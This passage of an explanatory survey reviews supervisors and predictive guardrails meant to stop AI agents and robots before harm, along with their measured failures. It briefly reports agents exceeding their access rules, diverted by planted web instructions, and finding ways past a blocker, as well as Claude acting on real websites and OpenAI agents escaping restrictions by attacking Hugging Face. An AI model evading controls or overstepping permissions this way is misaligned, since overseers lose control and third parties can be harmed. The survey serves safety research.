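These supervisors prevent many failures but are far from reliable. On the real robot with the Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues' supervisor reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about a quarter of the supervised runs still had a spill, usually a small one. Seo and colleagues note that their calibration covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system, and that the world model can also be wrong in familiar situations.

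Compression is another source of error. A world model learns to predict images, so it may discard a detail that matters only for safety. Mootz and colleagues measure the effect of this loss by grouping recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous actions, a supervisor that makes one decision per cell can't block the hazardous actions without also blocking the safe ones. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions lie in such mixed cells, the supervisor has to refuse at least 20% of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard.

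A trained classifier can make finer distinctions than the cells, so Mootz and colleagues use the measure to compare latents and build the supervisor from a classifier. To limit missed hazards, they calibrate the classifier's threshold on held-out hazards. With a tolerance of 5% and 99 held-out hazards, the threshold is the fifth-lowest danger score among them, and a new hazard has at most a 5% chance of scoring lower. A tolerance of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 held-out hazards. The bound holds even for a poor classifier, though the supervisor then usually refuses more safe actions. The bound assumes that new hazards resemble the held-out ones, an assumption that would fail for an agent like the one in Road Runner that discovers new ways to get past the Blocker.

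In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels, all with the same tolerance: training a classifier on top of an existing world model, training the world model itself on the labels, and training a separate image encoder only for safety. The separate encoder had the fewest safe actions in mixed cells. Its supervisor refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

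All these supervisors learn in advance what counts as a failure, but *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify it later with an image of the situation to avoid. During training, the program treats images from its data as possible failures. A calibrated measure of similarity determines how close a situation must be to the user's image to count as a failure.

### Dead ends in hospital records

Where experiments would endanger people, a program may have only records of past decisions to learn from. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The researchers looked for such states in the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died.

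They divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements and 25 possible treatments. The treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network learned a value $Q_D(s,a)$ for treatment $a$ in state $s$, using a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If the estimates were exact, $-Q_D(s,a)$ would be the lowest probability of death achievable after that treatment. A state is a dead end if this probability is 100% for every treatment. As a check, a second network estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery.

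The theory also caps the probability of choosing treatment $a$ at $1 + Q_D(s,a)$. If a treatment leads to a dead end 80% of the time, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. This cap is weaker than a block, and Fatemi and colleagues intend it as advice to doctors.

They tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. At 24 hours before death, the networks raised a red flag for more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, they identified 2.7% of the patients who died as in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Applied to the whole test group, the 48-hour rates would flag about eight patients who died and five who survived. More than a third of the flags would therefore be wrong, despite the low false-positive rate, because far more patients survived than died.

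A red flag also requires much less than a dead end does. Fatemi and colleagues set the threshold for $Q_D$ at −0.25, which means an estimated 25% risk of death, not the 100% that defines a dead end. They applied it to the median treatment instead of the best one, to reduce the effect of extreme errors in the estimates. These choices are sensible for an early warning, but a flag doesn't establish that every treatment would have failed. The researchers caution against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

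Better networks would not fully solve this problem, because the records show only what happened under the treatments doctors gave. If doctors never tried a certain combination of treatments on patients in a certain state, the network has to estimate its effect from other patients. The researchers also treated the last entry before an expected death as the point where the stay ended in death, including when a patient had asked for treatment to stop or staff had disconnected life support. If doctors usually withdraw care from patients in a certain state, nearly all of those patients die, and the network may learn to classify the state as hopeless because doctors treated it that way.

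The best evidence that treatment made a difference comes from Fatemi and colleagues' comparison of 77 survivors with 74 patients who died. The two groups had similar scores and were similarly ill before their first flag, but diverged afterwards. They also found that treatments with better estimated values had been available. However, the groups may have differed in ways the records don't show, and the study did not test the networks at another hospital or ask doctors to assess the advice. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny patients treatment.

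### Asking for help

An agent that can't tell whether an action is hazardous could ask somebody who can. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine when this is enough. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking on a shrinking proportion of steps.

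The agent needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar ones. If the agent uses the mentor's action from situation $x'$ in situation $x$, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, they prove that in general the agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in any other section. With $L = 1$, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of only 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times.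 Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the gap between agent and mentor and the proportion of steps with a question approach zero.

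The bound on the gap shrinks slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, it is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers describe the situation. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many steps if $n = 1$, but about 2 million times as many if $n = 10$. One of Nakamura and colleagues' latent states has 544 numbers. The bound describes the worst case, so an agent may do better in practice, but the bound offers little assurance for robots with cameras.

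The theorem also compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. If the agent drives a car into a place with no way out, the theorem compares what it does there with what the mentor would do there, and does not account for whether the mentor would have driven in. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible in the case that matters most for foreseeable hazards, where the agent has only one attempt and its actions irreversibly affect the situations that follow.

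### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

Bayesian methods keep a list of possible theories about the world and update the probability of each as data arrive. Plaut and colleagues avoid these methods because they often require too much computation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses them to find an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true.

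Suppose a supervisor considers four theories:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Risk of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 40% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 4.8%. With a limit of 10%, a supervisor that relied on this average would allow the action, even though the risk is 40% if theory C is true.

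Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk among all sufficiently plausible theories. They go through the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and those before it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the supervisor keeps A, B and C and drops D, which makes up 1% of the total. The highest remaining risk is 40%, so the supervisor blocks the action.

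There is a proof that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the probability the supervisor initially gave the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest remaining risk never falls below the true risk for any action. The data don't have to come from a fixed source, so the result also covers an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the supervisor can eventually rely on a simpler rule and use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk.

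The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, and the supervisor must be extremely cautious if the list is long. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward exceeds a certain level. With 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was very small, the supervisor rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a supervisor that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment therefore illustrates the bound but doesn't show a clear practical advantage over averaging.

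A supervisor for a realistic task would also have to search a vast number of theories while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to search quickly, but the networks' errors would weaken the guarantee, and an agent might learn to exploit those errors. They also list excessive caution as an open problem. One remedy they consider plausible is a human mentor who shows the agent harmless behaviour.

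## Predicting the consequences of actions by language-model agents

A language-model agent that works on a computer reads files, fills in web forms and runs commands. Nobody can list all the states of such a system, because a state includes the contents of every file and website the agent can reach. Designers describe the damage to avoid in sentences such as "do not publish personal data", because they can't measure it as a distance to a wall. The most convenient transition model is often another language model, which has learned from text what such commands usually do.

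*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmless-looking command with delayed effects. An agent has to run a project that needs a different version of the programming language Python. The agent changes the version that the whole computer uses instead of creating a separate environment for the project. The project now runs, so a supervisor that judges only the immediate result approves the change. But other services depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

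Developers usually call the supervisors of language-model agents guardrails. A predictive guardrail estimates what an action will lead to before allowing it.

### Asking a language model what will happen

SafePred makes its predictions in words:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the written safety rules into a structured list. The list also includes a general rule that each action must serve the task.
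2. When the agent proposes an action, a language model acting as the world model receives the proposal, a text outline of the screen, the task, the current plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps.
3. The world model describes what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it creates an obstacle that the agent can't undo. It then lists the rules that the action would break.
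4. A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and plan. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The long-term prediction is a summary and doesn't simulate each later screen. Chen and colleagues chose a summary because errors build up over many predicted steps and an attacker could interfere at any later point.

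SafePred was tested with an agent based on GPT-4o. In the WASP benchmark, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to divert the agent from its task, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules from 54.8% to 97.6%. In OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, it raised this share from 87% to 99% and task completion from 22% to 35%. With HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current situation, the agent kept to the rules in about 93% of tasks on both benchmarks. SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed per OS-Harm task.

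There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. Without a guardrail, the agent already followed the rules in 41 of these (93.2%), so SafePred could improve on only three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mainly test for immediate violations.

### Keeping a running estimate of risk

Calling a large language model before every action is slow, and the history it has to read keeps growing. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the history with a fixed-length list of numbers, which a small neural network updates at each step. In the paper's example, an agent exposes an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared workspace and later creating a public link to it, although each step looks routine on its own.

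For each proposed action, DreamGuard predicts the next list of numbers and calculates two scores from it. The first estimates whether the action causes harm immediately, and the second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps, so several weak signs can together trigger an alarm.

The network first learns to predict a compressed version of what the agent will observe next. It then trains on runs in which people have reviewed each step's label. The first harmful action gets a risk of 1, and the steps shortly before it get lower values the earlier they occur. Lin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on safe runs, so that only a chosen share of such runs should trigger an alarm.

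They compared DreamGuard with SafePred and other guardrails on recorded runs from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs detected | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs detected | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
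| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that also supplied its training runs. It intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs there, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and in 34.8% on ASSE-Security, where most harms are immediate. All the rates on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, so its test set was probably small.

SafePred's results are surprisingly poor compared with those in its paper. On two of the benchmarks, it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. The tests differ, because SafePred could help the agent revise its plan in the original experiments but only had to classify runs here. Still, a high score on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to performance on another.

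DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per decision, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in these tests. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. It can stop an action but doesn't suggest a safer one.

### Counting what the agent did before

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Pro2Guard*) estimates the risk from records of the agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Engineers reduce each situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. They then run the robot many times and count how often each combination of facts follows each of the others.

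The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose the robot is outside the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it has a 60% chance of returning, a 30% chance of staying out within the time limit, and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. The chance that it exceeds the limit before returning is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. If the designers tolerate at most 10%, ProbGuard intervenes by either stopping the robot or adding a warning to the text the language model uses to choose the next action.

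In simulated household tasks without ProbGuard, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. At the strictest setting, stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% of runs, but completion fell to 10.4%. Warning the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. After a warning, the agent can find another way to do the task, but it can also ignore the warning.

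Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The longest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but at the setting that produced it, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the setting without false alarms, it gave between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds of warning, and less than one second in three of seven scenarios. A car at 50 km/h needs 1.7 seconds to stop, so some of these warnings would come too late for the car to stop.

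The estimates can be wrong for two reasons. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, but their formal accuracy guarantee for the household tasks requires at least 530. The three facts may also leave out something that matters, such as whether the pot on the stove still contains water, and more runs would not correct that omission.

### What happens when agents have to obey predictions

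Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether the predictions themselves make agents safer. They compared an agent working without predictions, an agent that could request a prediction and was free to ignore it, and an agent supervised by a guardrail modelled on SafePred. The guardrail checked proposed actions and blocked those it rated too risky, after which the agent had to propose something else.

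The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, whose safety score penalises agents for going beyond their permitted tools, files and information. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, where "confirmed safe success" is the share of runs that verifiably completed the task and passed the safety checks. The table compares results without prediction to results with enforced prediction.

| Agent | Safety score, digital | Task completion, digital | Confirmed safe success, household |
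|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Enforced prediction raised the digital safety score for all four agents, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their tasks. Only Gemini clearly benefited on household tasks. Enforced prediction also made the models process 6.3 times as much text per digital task and 3.2 times as much per household task.

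Optional predictions helped less. They lowered the digital safety score for Qwen and GLM and raised it slightly for the other two. Agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of digital runs, and GPT never requested one in the household tasks. Agents usually changed their next action after requesting a prediction in a digital task, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In some runs, agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission. One submitted a compliance report after such a prediction, and the benchmark recorded a breach of its access rules.

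To measure the predictions separately, Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to identify risky actions in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risks beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never predicts risk is 95% accurate.

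The last experiment tampered with the predictions given to the Qwen agent on digital tasks:

| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal enforced prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverting the predictions makes the guardrail block actions it predicted to be safe and allow those it predicted to be risky. The safety score still rose, most likely because the agent did so little that it had few chances to break a rule. With Gemini, the inverted guardrail scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works well unless the agent also completes its tasks.

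The test with irrelevant explanations replaced only the explanation and kept the judgement of whether the action was risky. Safety could therefore have improved because the right actions were still blocked, while the drop in task completion shows that the agent needed the explanation to find an alternative. Zhao and colleagues instead take the result as further evidence that agents don't use the content of predictions properly.

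In the trial runs, the guardrail carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the outcome. Violations still occurred, even though the guardrail no longer had to predict what the action would do. Trying one action doesn't show whether there is still a safe way to continue, just as checking whether a car will immediately hit something doesn't show whether it can avoid a crash later.

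In one simulated household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and told the agent to switch off the strip first. It hadn't checked that this was possible, and the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guardrail estimated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and let it pour. The run failed its safety check.

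### Predicted harm is not the same as unavoidable harm

SafePred, DreamGuard and ProbGuard estimate whether harm will follow an action, but an action is hazardous when no policy could still avoid harm afterwards. ProbGuard's Markov chain can't show whether harm is avoidable, because it records what the agent usually does and leaves out the other choices the agent could make.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a company's server. It could move the account files to a trash folder that empties after 30 days. In earlier runs the agent never looked in the trash again, so a guardrail predicts a 90% chance that the company will lose the files. But the agent could restore them at any time during those 30 days.

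An agent might delete the only backup of a database. Making a new backup takes an hour, and the old disk that holds the database has a 1% chance of failing in that time. The guardrail predicts that there will probably be no harm. But if the disk fails, nobody can recover the data, and the agent cannot prevent the failure.

| Action | Risk if the agent behaves as usual | Lowest risk that any policy can achieve |
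|---|---|---|
| Move the accounts to the trash | 90% | 0% |
| Delete the only backup | 1% | 1% |

A guardrail with a 10% limit on predicted risk blocks the first action and allows the second, while a supervisor that applies the worst-case criterion allows the first and blocks the second. Harm is unlikely both for the software agent whose rollouts complete by themselves and for the agent that deletes the backup, but neither agent can rule it out after starting.

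The agent's usual behaviour is one of the policies it could follow, so the lowest achievable risk is never higher than the risk under that behaviour. A perfect predictor that looked indefinitely far ahead and tolerated no risk would therefore catch every hazard, but it would also block many actions that leave a way to avoid harm. Real guardrails miss hazards because they tolerate some risk, look only a limited distance ahead or predict wrongly.

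Blocking an action that leaves a way to avoid harm can still be sensible, because the company will lose the accounts if nobody restores them. But a supervisor that can act later could let the agent move them to the trash folder, then restore them itself before the 30 days are over. Replacing the agent's language model can also change the predicted risk, since the new model may behave differently, but it doesn't change the lowest achievable risk if the environment and the available actions stay the same.

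The mathematics of reachability doesn't guarantee that a guardrail tests for avoidability. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, score the internal state $z_t$ of a language model while it writes an answer:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(z_\tau).$$

Here $\ell$ is the margin to a harmful answer and $T$ is the end of the text. The score is the smallest margin along the continuation that the model would write without intervention. A safety value function would also take a maximum over alternative continuations. Without that maximum, a negative score means the model is heading for a harmful answer, but a different next sentence might still avoid it.

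### Bringing back the question of escape

Bajcsy and Fisac propose a supervisor that checks whether the AI system could still prevent harm, including harm that depends on what a person does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot only tells the child to get a bowl, the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safer answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

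Their score for a situation is

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \min_{\pi^{H}} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the AI system's internal representation of the interaction and $\ell$ is the margin to failure. The system chooses the policy $\pi^{AI}$ that keeps the smallest margin as large as possible, while the person's behaviour $\pi^{H}$ is the worst that the designers allow for. They might, for example, exclude people who knowingly hurt themselves. If the score is negative, the system can't guarantee that the person stays safe.

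Bajcsy and Fisac's "human–AI safety filter" applies the backup-policy check to each message or action, using a monitor to assess whether the backup policy would still work afterwards. They prove that the system never enters a state it represents as a failure, provided that the backup policy works at the start, the monitor is accurate and the person behaves within the assumed limits.

Whether a message leaves a way to avoid harm depends partly on when the person acts. If the child always waits for the next message, the chatbot can say "take a bowl" and warn about metal later. If the child might start the microwave straight away, the first message has to include the warning.

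The proof covers only failures that the AI system can represent. If the chatbot does not represent metal in a microwave as dangerous, the child can get hurt without the system ever entering a state it classifies as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models can supply much of this knowledge, and give what they call anecdotal evidence that GPT-4 can recognise a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard.

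In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built and tested a safety filter. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate a safety value function from text descriptions and to choose recovery actions. The model learned from simulated outcomes, such as collisions, rather than from people's judgements of whether an action sounded dangerous.

In one test, the filter, called ReGuard, steered a simulated car between obstacles using only a text description of the car's surroundings. The car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials. A version with direct access to the car's true position and direction succeeded in 85.2% of trials, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five general-purpose models, succeeded in 39.5%.

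Another test compared ReGuard with a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Pandya and colleagues paired this monitor with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of trials when it drove the whole way. The combination hardly improved on the unsupervised agents, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for the policy to recover. ReGuard, whose monitor and recovery policy were trained together, achieved the highest success rate with all three agents it supervised.

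But ReGuard was also too optimistic. It recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. This is the more dangerous kind of error for a supervisor, because it lets the agent continue on the mistaken assumption that harm can still be avoided.

The other tests were less demanding. In an online shop, an agent could remove up to five items from a basket to stay within a budget of $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, but so did GPT-4o without special training. In the last test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to another language model simulating a driver. It raised the share of safe journeys from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who accepted only urgent-sounding advice. Pandya and colleagues had told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out how to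 avoid harm.

Training such a filter requires a simulator that detects harm. Simulators exist for cars, but one for an office agent would have to reproduce the company's software and the reactions of colleagues and customers. Pandya and colleagues call this an open challenge for many kinds of agent. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of damage and must be retrained if that definition changes.

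### Giving the agent less power to cause harm

Designers can also reduce the number of consequences they have to foresee by limiting the actions an agent can take. For example, if an agent can't delete backups, its supervisor doesn't need to predict disk failures to judge whether a deletion is safe.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, calculate which tools an agent may use in each situation. They describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder. They assume that the agent always picks the permitted action most likely to lead to harm, rather than predicting what it will do. If the risk over the whole task is too high, their program removes permitted actions one at a time, starting with those that reduce the risk most for the least loss of usefulness. Because the calculation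 covers the worst possible agent, it stays valid when developers install a new language model.

The probabilities come from records of earlier tool calls, with a margin for what the records may have missed. For an action with $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ records, the true probability of harm can exceed the recorded frequency by up to

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

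where $R$ is the number of combinations of situation and action, and $1-\delta$ is the required confidence. With two outcomes, 50 combinations and 95% confidence, 1,000 harmless records still leave a possible risk of 6.2% per call. Reducing this to 0.6% takes 100,000 records. The engineers can avoid this margin for an action only if they already know that it can't cause harm.

In tests, the method prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs with seven agents, six of them based on language models. It also remained valid when the records contained no example of one hazard, whereas a calculation based on the recorded frequencies wrongly indicated that the system was safe. Engineers must list every possible outcome of each action, and the guarantee no longer holds if they leave one out.

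Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a human. Harm is then avoidable in every state until it happens, so only actions that may directly cause damage are hazardous. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits files, since the files stay as they are when it stops. It fails when a process continues without the agent, as when a robot has left a stove on. Designers would have to count starting such a process unattended as damage, or build in a safe way to stop it.

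A developer can also remove an agent's access after supervision fails. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Without a connection, nobody has to predict how an outside website will respond to each request. But evaluators also can't observe how the agent handles the live internet, which it may have to use after release. The restriction also fails if agents can escape it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.
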